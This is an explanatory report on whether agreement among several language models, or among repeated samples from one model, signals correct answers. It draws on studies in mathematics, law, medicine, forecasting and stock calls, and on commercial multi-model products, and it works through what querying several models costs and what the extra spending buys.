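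Any score based on agreement has a problem with questions that have several good answers. If one model names Europa as a moon of Jupiter and another names Io, they disagree even though both are right. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) measured the effect within a single model, Llama 3.1 70B. Its accuracy was 48.0% on questions with one correct answer and 61.7% on questions with six, while its average confidence, computed from semantic entropy, fell from 60.8% to 45.2%. Hamidieh and colleagues saw a related pattern across their question sets. Cross-model disagreement was a better warning on sets where the models tended to succeed on the same questions, and it was worst on summaries, which can be good in many ways.

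### When the whole panel is wrong together

Unanimity is the simplest signal to act on. Liu measured how often four models from different developers all gave the same answer, and how often that answer was right. The last column shows the shared-error floor, which is the proportion of all questions on which the four models gave the same wrong answer.

| Test | Unanimous | Right when unanimous | Shared-error floor |
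|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 85.0% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| GSM8K | 93.5% | 98.5% | 1.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 53.4% | 92.5% | 4.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 33.3% | 100% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPQA | 13.1% | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.0% | 70.2% | 14.3% |

On MATH-500, accepting only unanimous answers left almost no errors and still covered most of the test. On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, between a quarter and a third of unanimous answers were wrong, or slightly fewer on GPQA. Liu attributes the difference to the shared-error floor, but the floor alone doesn't determine how far to trust unanimity. It has to be divided by how often the panel is unanimous:

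$$\Pr[\text{wrong}\mid\text{unanimous}]=\frac{\text{floor}}{\text{share unanimous}}.$$

All four models gave the same wrong answer on 4.0% of OlympiadBench questions and 3.0% of GPQA questions. But only $4.0/53.4 = 7.5\%$ of the unanimous answers on OlympiadBench were wrong, against $3.0/13.1 = 23\%$ on GPQA, because the models were unanimously right much less often on GPQA. Shared errors are a more serious problem on MMLU-Pro, where all four models gave the same wrong answer on one question in seven.

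Some of these figures rest on very few questions. The panel was unanimous on only 16 of the 60 AIME problems. If unanimous answers were right 83% of the time, 16 out of 16 would still happen about once in twenty tries. The GPQA figure comes from only 26 unanimous answers. The grader rejected two of them only for their format, and counting those as right would raise the figure from 77% to 85%. One of the real errors was on a question about a particle accelerator, where all four models set up the calculation in the same way and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. The doubts about Liu's grading of MMLU-Pro also apply here.

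Agreement was also informative in Liu's programming test. When the programs from all four models behaved alike, the chosen program passed the final tests 95.2% of the time. When they didn't, it passed 52.9% of the time, though there were only 17 such problems out of 164.

In Ding's data, models from two developers often agreed on wrong answers. GPT-4.1 and each of three Claude models had 46 GPQA questions in common, and gave the same majority answer on 22 to 29 of them, depending on the Claude model. That answer was wrong on ten questions with Claude Haiku 4.5, ten with Sonnet 4.6, and six with Opus 4.7. More than a third of GPT-4.1's agreements with Haiku, and more than a third of those with Sonnet, were therefore on wrong answers.

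The models' wrong answers matched more often than chance would predict. When GPT-4.1 and Sonnet were both wrong, they chose the same option 71% of the time, compared with 38% for random pairings that preserved each model's preferences among the answer letters. The figures were 67% and 31% for GPT-4.1 and Haiku, and 50% and 27% for GPT-4.1 and Opus. The gap for Opus could be due to chance, because it and GPT-4.1 were both wrong on only 12 questions. Each model also agreed strongly with itself on the shared errors, so combining agreement within models with agreement between them would not have exposed these errors. All four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions, and a faulty answer key may explain some of these. On one, every model chose D but the key gave B.

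### Learning how to combine the signals

A system trained on questions with known answers can learn which patterns of agreement and confidence go with right answers, whereas a plain vote treats all agreement alike. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, built such a system from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each answer, the system collects its similarity to the other answers, the model's stated confidence and token probabilities, ratings that one of the three models gives the reasoning, and each model's past accuracy. A small neural network then estimates the probability that the answer is right, and the system returns the answer with the highest estimate.

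Kallem trained and tested the learned system on four sets of 1,000 questions, keeping 200 from each for the test. Average accuracy was 52.2% for a majority vote, 54.6% for five samples from Llama 3 8B, 55.6% for the best single model and 60.3% for the learned system. On TruthfulQA, Kallem looked at questions that offered both a plausible falsehood and a noncommittal option such as "I don't know". The majority vote chose the falsehood on 36.4% of them, the best single model on 33.7% and the learned system on 26.1%.

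A plain vote thus gave more false answers than one well-chosen model, while a trained combination gave fewer. The combination's probabilities were also more accurate. When it put the chance of an answer being right between 80% and 90%, 78% of the answers were right, compared with 65% for the best single model. In a simpler version of the system, removing the similarity between answers lowered average accuracy by 5.1 points, and removing confidence and past accuracy lowered it by 3.8, so agreement and the single-model information each added something the other lacked.

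There are reasons to treat these results with caution. The falsehood rates come from at most 200 questions, so the gap between the best model and the learned system is 15 questions or fewer. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so a sample of 1,000 must contain repeats or additions. In one example, most of the models repeat a myth about vaccines while two others avoid it, which is impossible with three models. The comparison is also uneven because the learned system was trained on thousands of labelled answers, while labels were used for the single model only to identify it as the best.

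Pawar and colleagues used labeled data to train a classifier on the agreement among a single model's responses and the model's token probabilities. Across 26 combinations of model and test, this classifier had the best or tied for the best AUROC in 11, and came within 0.05 of the best in 20. It was less useful for GPT-5.4, the newest model they tested, where scores that needed no training led or tied on six of seven tests. Most of the tests had 200 questions or fewer, and the leading score's confidence interval always overlapped that of at least one other score.

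### The missing rival

Only some of these experiments gave both sides the same number of responses. Till and colleagues used 40 for each, and Hamidieh and colleagues used ten. Kumar and colleagues used five for each with the larger models, but compared seven models with five prompts when testing the smaller ones. Kallem's system used one answer from each of three models, plus extra calls to rate the reasoning, while the best single model gave one answer. Ding did not set an equal number of responses for each method. The stated percentage was an average of ten, and P(True) judged a majority answer, which itself took repeated sampling to find.

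A larger gap is in which single-model scores were tested. Till and colleagues compared panels only with a single model's entropy, not its stated confidence or P(True). Hamidieh and colleagues tested far more scores, but none involved further training of the model. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to state its confidence as a percentage, and those percentages had an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA, using a single response. The cross-model score for Mistral-7B averaged 0.72, using ten responses. The models and questions differ, so the two figures don't establish which method is better, but they are close enough that a method that beats an ordinary model's percentages may not beat a trained model's.

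Liu's tests of trained verifiers come closest to filling the gap. Verifiers are separate models trained to score solutions, mostly in mathematics. The best of four verifiers picked a right solution 1 percentage point less often than the panel on MATH-500, a difference that could be due to chance, and 3.6 points less often on GPQA, which is outside the verifiers' specialty. But a verifier judges another model's work rather than its own, and the experiment compared how well each method chose answers, not how well it identified wrong ones.

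A direct test would score the same answers with both a panel and a model trained for calibration, at equal cost. The panel would also need to learn from the same labelled questions as the model, since otherwise a difference in training could look like a difference between agreement and confidence.

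## Results from medicine, law, forecasting and commercial products

Recent studies in law, medicine and finance test voting on the kinds of questions that professionals ask, and some of their panels consist of widely used commercial models. In some studies, the models also give numerical answers, which can be averaged instead of counted as votes. These studies don't compare majority voting with a single model's confidence either.

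### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without web access on 305 multiple-choice questions covering ten areas of law. Each question had four options and one right answer. Law students and the project's legal team wrote the questions, and specialists reviewed them.

| Way of answering | Questions right |
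|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Majority vote | 84.3% |
| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| At least one model right | 98.4% |

The vote was more accurate than 11 of its 15 members, but Gemini alone got 19 more questions right than the vote did. Gemini's lead is unlikely to be luck, because Gemini was significantly more accurate than each of the other 14 models on the same questions. A multiple-choice test may also be enough to find the best model for other legal work, because the models' ranking on these questions had a correlation of 0.94 with their ranking on written answers.

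At least one of 15 random guessers would be correct about as often as the 98.4% in the last row, so that figure is not evidence of knowledge. Manrique and colleagues interpret it differently, concluding that the models collectively "know" nearly every answer and that shared errors keep a vote from recovering it.

As evidence of shared errors, they report that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure seems to be the share of wrong answers that fell on the most popular wrong option, which overstates the overlap, as it did in *ADAGE*. That share is 100% whenever only one model is wrong, so the 87% isn't comparable with the 60% that Kim and colleagues found for pairs of models.

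Differences in the models' ability could also explain much of the vote's shortfall. The weakest model was right on only 57.7% of the questions, and its vote counted as much as Gemini's. The study does not report a result for a vote among the strongest models. If the top three models' errors were independent, their majority would be right about 96% of the time. Shared errors would lower that figure, perhaps below Gemini's 90.5%. The experiment also tested only a plain majority, so it does not rule out better results from other rules that need no answer key, such as Ai and colleagues' weighted vote.

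Only five questions were missed by all 15 models, and most of these look like poor tests of legal knowledge. The right answer to two of them was "both" or "none", an option that models tend to avoid. One depended on a government resolution that the models couldn't see, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a contested doctrine.

The models did much worse on written answers, which are what lawyers usually need. On a scale from 0 to 1, no model averaged above 0.45 for factual correctness, and only about half of the legal norms the models cited were correct. The others were the wrong norm or didn't exist. The study didn't test agreement between models on these answers. Agreement might be a better guide here than on multiple choice, because two models are unlikely to invent the same citation, although both may cite the same real but irrelevant article.

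### Unanimous answers to medical questions

In medicine, a unanimous wrong answer is especially dangerous because it gives a doctor no reason to check. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, measured how often this happens in a system that asks one small model, Qwen3-8B, each question eight times. If the eight answers differ, the system searches a medical library and asks again, showing the model the documents and its earlier answers. It stops when all eight agree or after eight rounds. The table shows first-round results on four sets of multiple-choice questions.

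| Questions | All eight answers agree | Wrong when all agree |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine only | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29% | 79.0% |

Multiplying the two columns gives the share of all questions with a unanimous wrong answer, which is 8% on MedQA and 23% on MedXpertQA. A doctor who checked only the divided votes would miss all of these errors.

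The votes came from one model, so the table doesn't show how often a panel of different models would be unanimously wrong. The rate of unanimous errors also depends on the model. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a model of similar size trained for medical reasoning, was wrong on 6.2% of its unanimous MedQA answers. In the twelve-model medical test described earlier, voting across different models was slightly less accurate than the best model alone.

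The experiment also shows that agreement loses its value once the answers are no longer independent. On MedQA, the first vote had an AUROC of 0.68, but the final vote had one of 0.51, close to chance. By the final vote nearly every question had reached unanimity, because the system keeps asking until it does. In later rounds the system also prompts the model to answer "towards lower entropy", which amounts to telling it to converge. When all eight answers agreed immediately, 13.4% were wrong, but when agreement took until the fourth round, 58.2% were wrong. A system that reports only its final agreement therefore leaves out the most useful information, which is how much the answers agreed at first and how many rounds they took to become unanimous.

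Wang and colleagues also tested confidence scores, both on all the MedQA questions and on those where the first vote was unanimous.

| Score | AUROC, all questions | AUROC, unanimous first votes |
|---|---|---|
| First-round agreement | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| P(True) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Stated confidence | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Token probability | 0.40 | 0.68 |

Agreement was the best of these scores over all the questions, while token probability was misleading. But token probability was the best score among the unanimous answers, which agreement cannot tell apart. A system could therefore use the vote to find the divided answers, then use the model's confidence to decide which unanimous answers to check. An AUROC of 0.68 would still leave many errors among the answers the system trusted.

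The researchers test a unanimous answer by searching for evidence against it and asking the model again. With a neutral instruction, this overturned 12.0% of the 100 wrong unanimous answers on MedQA and 3.6% of the 646 right ones, so it would flag about 12 errors and raise about 23 false alarms. The documents found in the search caused these reversals, since telling the model to play devil's advocate without them overturned none of the 746 answers.

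They then combined this test with a measure of whether the model's eight explanations supported one another, and set a threshold meant to keep the error rate below 15%. The system answered 55% of the unanimous questions and got 9.0% of those wrong. Answering all the unanimous questions would have produced an error rate of 13.4%, which also meets the target. The method's advantage is a statistical guarantee that the target will hold on similar questions. With 875 more labelled questions for setting the threshold, the system could answer 89% of the unanimous questions under the same target.

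Panels can also include doctors. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, PNAS, 2025) combined physicians' diagnoses with those of five language models on 2,133 written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models. The researchers attribute this to physicians and models making different kinds of errors. Panels need this variety, but panels of similar models often lack it. However, written cases leave out much of a doctor's work, such as deciding what to ask the patient.

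### Averaging numbers instead of counting votes

Many professional questions have numerical answers, such as a probability or a quantity. Averaging these answers can give a different result from voting. Suppose three models estimate the chance of an event at 55% and two estimate it at 5%. If each model votes for the outcome it rates as more likely, "yes" wins three to two. But the average estimate is 35%, which favors "no", because averaging takes account of how far each estimate is from 50%.

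An average can also be better than every answer that went into it. If the true quantity is 10,000 and two models estimate 1,000 and 100,000, each is wrong by a factor of ten. Their errors are −1 and +1 in powers of ten, so the average on that scale is exactly right. The all-wrong rate therefore doesn't limit the accuracy of an average as it does for a vote. But errors cancel only if some estimates are too high and others too low. If the models had estimated 100 and 1,000, the average would be about 316, which is further from the truth than the estimate of 1,000.

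In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) took the median forecast of 12 models on 31 yes/no questions. The median's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 human forecasters, though 31 questions are too few to detect a small difference. The models' forecasts averaged more than 50% even though the outcomes were split almost evenly, so the models shared a lean towards "yes", which taking the median doesn't remove when most of them have it.

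Fortuna and Bertalanič worked out how much averaging can remove. Their 15 open models made Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of quantities that are hard to measure or look up. For one model, they split the error of each estimate, in powers of ten, into three parts:

$$e=\mu+c+u.$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's average error over all questions, $c$ is the additional error that it repeats every time it answers a particular question, and $u$ varies from one answer to the next. If $A$ is the variance of $c$ and $B$ is the average variance of $u$, averaging $N$ answers leaves an expected squared error of

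$$\mu^2+A+\frac{B}{N}.$$

Only the last term shrinks as answers are added. For the typical model, $A/(A+B)$ is 0.91, the correlation mentioned earlier between one model's answers, so even an unlimited number of answers could remove less than a tenth of the variance. Teams of 30 copies reduced the average error by a median of 1.7% and by 5.4% at most. If errors of the same size had been in random directions, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

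Using different models helped a little more. Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of a single model. But none of the 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team of copies of the best model.

Letting the models debate made their estimates look more reliable without making them much better. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of estimates within a team by 93% but left the repeated error almost unchanged. Models that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's improved just as much. Someone who saw five similar estimates after a debate could easily mistake their agreement for precision, which is the same mistake as trusting the final vote in the medical system.

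Most of these models had fewer than 15 billion parameters, and a single estimate was often wrong by a factor of more than 100, so stronger models may have less shared error. The formula also applies to them, but their values of $A$ and $B$ could differ.

### Three models that nearly always say "Buy"

Stock predictions test models on future outcomes, which cannot have been in their training data. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks from February to November 2026. A "Buy" was correct if the price rose over about a month, and a "Sell" if it fell. In the 177 cases where all three models made a call and the outcome was known, the majority was right 59.9% of the time, while individual models averaged 60.1%.

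The correlation between the models' errors was 0.96, so by the formula for effective votes, the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. Three independent models of the same accuracy would have had a correct majority 64.9% of the time. That would have been a gain of only about five points, because voting among three models helps little when each is only slightly better than a coin toss.

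The correlation is so high because the models nearly always voted the same way. All three voted "Buy" in 97.0% of votes in calm markets and 95.6% after a fall in the market. When all three vote "Buy", they are all right or all wrong depending on whether the price rises, whatever their reasons. The correlation therefore measures a shared tendency to vote "Buy" and doesn't show that the models analyze companies in the same way.

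The three-way votes also leave out disagreements in which one model recommended "Buy" and another "Hold", because Zhang doesn't count "Hold" as a call. Claude made 1,109 calls and Gemini 685, but all three models made a call on the same stock and day only 189 times. The models therefore disagreed more often than the 97% suggests.

That omission may matter, because results were better when all three made a call. In calm markets, unanimous Buys were right 61.9% of the time, compared with 48.1% for all of Claude's calls and 49.7% for all of Gemini's. Agreement may have helped identify the better calls, even though voting did not improve them. This is weak evidence, because the unanimous calls covered different stocks and days from the rest and the month-long periods overlapped, so a few rising stocks could account for the difference.

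Only three of the 161 three-way votes that Zhang sorted by market conditions were split between Buy and Sell, too few to test the effect of open disagreement. When a trading rule sold every stock for which DeepSeek's call was "Sell", 58.5% of the sales were followed by a fall, compared with 51.4% of random sales on the same days. The rule made only 53 sales, so the difference could easily be luck. All the calls come from one author's records over nine months with a single large sell-off, so the models' tendency to favour buying might cost more or less in another market.

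### What the makers of multi-model products have measured

Companies now sell agreement between models as a feature. *What is Model Council?*, a help page by Castellano for the AI search company Perplexity, describes a service that sends a question to three models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another model reads their outputs and writes one answer that shows where they agree and differ. Castellano promises "more reliable answers" but gives no measurement of reliability. According to CIOL, a technology news site, the product addresses the problem of choosing a model when none is best at everything. Thomson Reuters describes its main selling point as the warning users get when the models diverge.

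Microsoft offers a feature with the same name in Researcher, the part of its Copilot assistant that writes research reports. A GPT model and a Claude model each write a full report, and the system adds a summary of where the reports agree, where they differ and what each contributes. Microsoft says on its help page that users can then choose between the reports or combine them "with higher confidence", but it gives no evidence there on whether that confidence is justified.

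Neither product takes a majority vote, so results on voting apply to them only in part. Microsoft's uses two models, so there is no majority when they disagree. Perplexity's leaves the final answer to a model that can choose a minority answer or write a new one. The model that writes the summary can also make mistakes, such as treating two claims as equivalent when they differ in an important detail. When research tools search the web, two models may agree because they read the same page, and tests without web access don't capture this source of shared error.

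Microsoft has published a measurement for a different feature, Critique, in which a Claude model reviews a GPT model's draft before the user sees it. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Copilot blog, reports that Researcher with Critique improved the overall score on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks in ten fields, by 7.0 points, with a standard error of 1.9. This result concerns review by a second model, not agreement between two separate reports. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program* introduces Critique and Model Council together and then cites the DRACO result as evidence for multi-model systems in general, so readers could easily credit Model Council with a gain that nobody measured for it.

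Even for Critique, the benchmark can't isolate the benefit of the second model, because the systems it was compared with came from other companies and differ from Researcher in more than the number of models. A fairer test would run Researcher with Critique, without it, and with GPT reviewing its own draft. DRACO scores completeness and objectivity as well as accuracy, so a higher total doesn't necessarily mean fewer false statements.

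Independent tests matter because companies can greatly overstate how well their products work. Manrique and colleagues cite an American study in which legal research tools that their makers had advertised as "hallucination-free" answered incorrectly between 17% and 33% of the time. To justify trusting the points on which a council agrees, a company would have to check a sample of those points and report how many were true, then do the same for claims that only one model made.

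### Withholding a record or correcting it

InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* reports a benchmark of six reliability layers, which are checks developers add to a system to handle a model's errors. Voting and self-correction sorted the output by how far to trust it and withheld the doubtful records, but they did not recover accuracy.

The difference is easy to miss if one looks only at the accuracy of the records a system releases. Suppose a model produces 100 records and 80 are right. The voting models disagree on 25 of them, 12 wrong and 13 right, and the system withholds all 25. Of the remaining 75, 67 are right, so accuracy rises from 80% to 89%. But the system now delivers 67 right records instead of 80, and a person has to deal with the other 25.

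InfoQ therefore recommends tracking yield as well as accuracy. In the example, the yield of correct records falls from 80% to 67%. Whether withholding records is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error would do and whether someone is available to check the withheld records.

In the benchmark, fixed checks also beat paid models. A fixed check might test whether a date exists or whether a product code appears in a database, and for such facts InfoQ recommends replacing the model with a lookup. A lookup can correct a wrong record without needing enough correct answers to win a vote. The initial extraction also limits yield, since later checks can't restore information that the first model missed. These conclusions come from one benchmark, and voting does correct answers on other tasks, such as school mathematics.

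### How people respond to agreement

A warning reduces harm only if people act on it. In a randomized trial that Wang and colleagues cite, wrong suggestions from a language model lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, even though the physicians had been trained to use AI and could choose whether to consult the model.

The trial concerned wrong suggestions, not agreement between models. Several models that repeat the same mistake might mislead people more than a single model would, because agreement looks like confirmation. A dissenting answer might make people check, or lead them to choose the answer they already preferred. Wang and colleagues propose giving clinicians the record of dissent and the evidence against an answer, but haven't tested whether clinicians find these useful.

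An experiment could separate these effects by giving different groups of doctors the same wrong diagnosis. One group would see it presented as a single model's answer, a second as the unanimous answer of three models, and a third as the winner of a two-to-one vote. The doctors would also need to see correct diagnoses presented in the same ways, because otherwise a display that made them distrust every answer would look like a success.

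## What querying several models costs and what the money buys

Paying several models to vote is worthwhile only if it helps more than spending the same money on a stronger model, longer reasoning, a search for sources or more answers from one model.

### Fees, delay and the price of a score

Developers charge by the token. OpenAI sets separate prices for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. Google counts "thinking tokens", the reasoning a model produces before its answer, as output, which costs several times as much as input. The table gives the cost of 1,000 questions if each call uses 200 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, including reasoning. The GPT-6 prices are from OpenAI, the Claude price from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the Gemini price from Puter's developer guide, *Gemini API Pricing* (2026).

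| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Date of price | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | September 2026 | $0.52 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | September 2026 | $10.40 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 / $20 | December 2026 | $20.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | November 2026 | $41.60 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | September 2026 | $52.00 |

A panel of Sol, Argon and Fable would cost $72.80, and Fable accounts for more than half of that, so the number of models is a poor guide to the total cost. If all answers were the same length, one from Fable would cost as much as two from Argon, four from Sol or eighty from Luna. In practice, their lengths differ. OpenAI says it trained Astra to finish tasks in fewer tokens, but Astra would have to use only a fifth as many tokens as Sol to cost the same.

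Asking one model several times about a long document costs less than asking several similarly priced models once each. OpenAI charges somewhat more than the usual input price to store text, then a tenth of the usual price when the same model reads it again soon afterward. With a 20,000-token document and 1,000-token answers, four answers from Sol cost about 10 cents. One answer from each of four different models at Sol's prices would cost 20 cents in total, because each model would read the document at the full rate.

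The models can run at the same time, so a panel takes as long as its slowest member. Slow responses become more common as the panel grows. If each model independently takes more than ten seconds on 5% of questions, a four-model panel takes that long on $1-0.95^4=18.5\%$ of them. A system can sometimes avoid the wait by stopping once the result is settled, for example when the first two of three models agree.

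Free-text answers add another expense because they have to be grouped by meaning. Testing every pair for entailment in both directions takes 12 checks for four answers and 90 for ten. Comparing each new answer with one member of each existing group takes fewer. Till and colleagues avoided these checks by using only tasks where a program could compare the final answers.

Confidence scores vary even more in price. A stated percentage adds perhaps ten tokens to an answer, or 10 cents per 1,000 questions with Sol. P(True) needs a second call, but it costs only about $2.40, even if the model rereads the whole answer, because the call is mostly reading. Semantic entropy, which measures one model's agreement with itself, costs $104 with ten samples, before any grouping. That is more than the three-model panel above. Till and colleagues' panels cost less than sampling the strongest member 40 times,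 but mainly because part of the budget went to cheaper models.

### The price of an extra right answer

Suppose each call costs one cent, roughly the price of a Sol answer in the table. One model answers 1,000 questions for $10 and gets 800 right. A vote among four such models costs $40 and gets 830 right. The additional $30 buys 30 right answers, at $1 each. If a panel adds $c$ dollars to the cost of a question and $g$ to accuracy, the price of an extra right answer is

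$$\frac{c}{g}=\frac{0.03}{0.03}=\$1.$$

The vote is worth paying for only when a wrong answer would cause more than $1 of harm. The average cost per right answer hides this threshold, because 1.25 cents for the single model and 4.8 cents for the panel both look trivial.

The value of adding models depends at least as much on the gain in accuracy as on the price per call. When Liu enlarged panels from two models to six, average accuracy rose from 41% to 73% on AIME 2024, but only from 96% to 99% on GSM8K, where there was little room to improve. At one cent a call, the four added models would cost 12.5 cents per extra right answer on the first test and $1.33 on the second. When a vote is less accurate than the panel's best member, as in most of the randomly formed panels described earlier, paying for the whole panel produces more errors than querying that member alone.

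A panel can also be worth its price for showing which answers to check. Suppose a person finds 120 errors by checking the 250 answers on which four models disagree most, but would have found 90 by checking the 250 with the lowest stated confidence. The panel costs $30 more and exposes 30 more errors. At two minutes per check and $30 an hour, labor costs $250 under either method, far more than the models do. Someone using the confidence score could spend the $30 on 30 more checks, but would find as many errors only if all 30 of those answers were wrong.

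### Asking more models only when two disagree

Many questions don't need the whole panel. In Liu's cascade, two open models answer every problem. If they agree, the system accepts their answer, and otherwise it asks two more models and takes a vote. If $e$ is the share of problems on which the first two disagree, the average number of calls is

$$2(1-e)+4e=2+2e.$$

On MATH-500, the first two models disagreed on 11% of problems, so the average was 2.22 calls per problem. The last column of the table shows the extra calls divided by the gain in accuracy over the two-model panel.

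| Test | Sent to four models | Calls per problem | Two models right | Cascade right | Extra calls per extra right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3% | 2.07 | 96.1% | 97.3% | 6 |
| MATH-500 | 11% | 2.22 | 92.0% | 95.6% | 6 |
| AIME 2024 | 60% | 3.20 | 40.0% | 70.0% | 4 |
| AIME 2025 | 63% | 3.27 | 23.3% | 43.3% | 6 |
| GPQA | 70% | 3.40 | 31.3% | 36.9% | 25 |

The extra calls added right answers at a similar rate on all the mathematics tests, because the cascade made them only on disputed problems. The rate was far lower on GPQA, though the doubts about Liu's grading of that test apply here too.

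The cascade was exactly as accurate as the full four-model vote on every test. This was nearly guaranteed, because once two of four models agree, the other two can at most produce a tie, so stopping early can change the result only in a 2–2 split. But the cascade gives less warning of possible errors. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement among four, and no other model checks an error that the first two share.

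The cascade can save a larger share of the money than of the calls. If the first two models cost 0.2 cents each and the other two cost 2 cents each, the full panel costs 4.4 cents per problem. At MATH-500's rate of disagreement, the cascade costs 0.84 cents, which is 81% less, and makes 44% fewer calls. At AIME 2024's rate, it costs 2.8 cents.

The same idea works within one model if sampling stops once the answers agree well enough. Ding simulated this on the stored GPT-4.1 answers. An adaptive rule needed an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50, or 60% fewer, and the majority was wrong just as often. When GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, the rule needed about nine samples, or 82% fewer.

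No rule could save that much and be certain of the winner, because with 50 planned samples an answer needs 26 votes before the rest can't overtake it. An average of 19.8 samples means that the rule often stopped while the result could still change. Stopping early didn't reduce accuracy here, but the majority was wrong on 60.3% of the questions either way, so the rule saved money without improving the answers. Even when agreement is too weak to show that an answer is true, it can still be evidence that more samples from the same model won't change it.

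### When a stronger model should take over

A cascade can also send doubtful questions from a cheap model to a stronger one. Whether this beats choosing questions at random depends on how well the score finds the cheap model's errors. Let the cheap model have accuracy $a_L$ and the strong one $a_H$. If the system escalates a share $b$ of the questions, and the cheap model is wrong on a share $w$ of those, overall accuracy is

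$$a_L+b\,\bigl[a_H-(1-w)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the strong model's accuracy on the escalated questions minus the cheap model's. The formula assumes that the strong model does as well on these questions as on any others. If the escalated questions are chosen at random, $w$ is the cheap model's overall error rate, $1-a_L$.

In Chen's experiment, GPT-5-nano answered 74.8% of questions correctly with a vote over five samples, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 92.1% correctly. A system that chose questions at random to send to Opus would have to send $0.152/0.173=88\%$ of them to reach 90% accuracy. If a score perfectly identified the questions GPT-5-nano had got wrong, the system would have to send only $0.152/0.921=17\%$.

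Chen used GPT-5-nano's agreement with itself as the score, which had an AUROC of 0.90, and then added noise to it. As the AUROC fell to 0.51, the cascade's advantage over random choice at the same budget shrank from 12.1 percentage points to 1.2. The original advantage was still 11.4 points when Chen set the threshold on separate questions, so it did not come from tuning on the test questions.

Even with a good score, a cascade isn't necessarily the cheapest way to get right answers. Chen's best policy for minimizing dollars per right answer was to use GPT-5-nano alone. The cascade made sense only when errors were expensive enough to justify paying a stronger model for accuracy the cheap one couldn't give.

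Ding's routing experiment sent GPQA questions with low self-agreement from a cheaper GPT-4.1 model to a more expensive one, which was nominally stronger but not better in practice.

| Policy | Majority answer right |
|---|---|
| Always GPT-4.1 nano | 30% |
| Always GPT-4.1 mini | 40% |
| Always GPT-4.1 | 33% |
| Escalate at random | 30–34% |
| Escalate when agreement is low | 30–36% |
| Perfect choice of model | 44% |

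Agreement was slightly better than chance at choosing which questions to escalate, but using the mid-tier model for every question was better than either. The formula shows why, since the bracket is zero or negative if the expensive model is no more accurate on the questions it receives, and finding the hard questions then doesn't help. Even a perfect router would have gained only 4 points over GPT-4.1 mini.

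Getting a confidence score also costs money. A stated percentage is nearly free, but measuring self-agreement requires several samples before deciding whether to escalate. At the September prices, twenty answers from Luna cost as much as one from Sol, so a system that took twenty samples from Luna to decide whether to call Sol would do better to call Sol from the start.

### Other ways to spend the same budget

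More samples from one model soon stop helping much. In Liu's test on AIME 2024, Qwen3-235B's majority vote improved little after about eight samples, and with 32 samples it was right on 43.3% of problems. Four different models, each answering once, were right on 70.0% with an eighth as many calls. The four models also did better on OlympiadBench and GPQA, but the two methods nearly tied on MATH-500.

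The result is stronger evidence against resampling Qwen than against resampling in general, because 12 samples from DeepSeek-V3.2 matched the four-model vote over the two AIME sets. But Chen's mixed panels beat repeated samples from the best of six similar models. That is a reason for someone who already has several models of similar quality and price to spread the calls among them.

If the available models are weak, the money may be better spent on a strong one. A vote over five GPT-5-nano samples was 17 points less accurate than Opus 4.8. One Fable answer costs as much as eighty from Luna, but Liu's results suggest that most of those votes would add nothing. The choice between one Fable answer and a panel of four models at Sol's price is closer, and depends on how accurate each is on the buyer's own questions.

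Longer reasoning is another option. In Ding's data, asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step raised the share of right answers by 6.7 points on GPQA and 6.9 on AIME. The accuracy of the majority answer rose by a similar amount, though the gain on GPQA was less certain, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 13.2 points. Reasoning costs more because the model writes more. If a reply grows from 250 tokens to 1,000, one reasoned answer costs about as much as four short ones. The gains make reasoning a serious alternative to voting, but Ding didn't compare the two at equal cost, so we can't tell which is better value.

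OpenAI and Google also halve their prices for work that doesn't need an immediate response. Someone with a large set of records to process overnight could therefore ask two models for the standard price of one. The same discount applies to a single model, so it makes an extra right answer cheaper without changing which method is more accurate.

### Checking sources before the vote

Searching for evidence can correct an error that every model shares, which voting can't do. A search is also no longer expensive compared with asking another model. OpenAI charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, or one cent each, plus the cost of the text the model reads. Google charged $14 per 1,000 search queries in May 2026, after a free allowance, and one request can trigger several queries. If a search returns 5,000 tokens of text, a Sol answer with one search costs about 3 cents, which is less than the cost of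 four Sol answers without a search.

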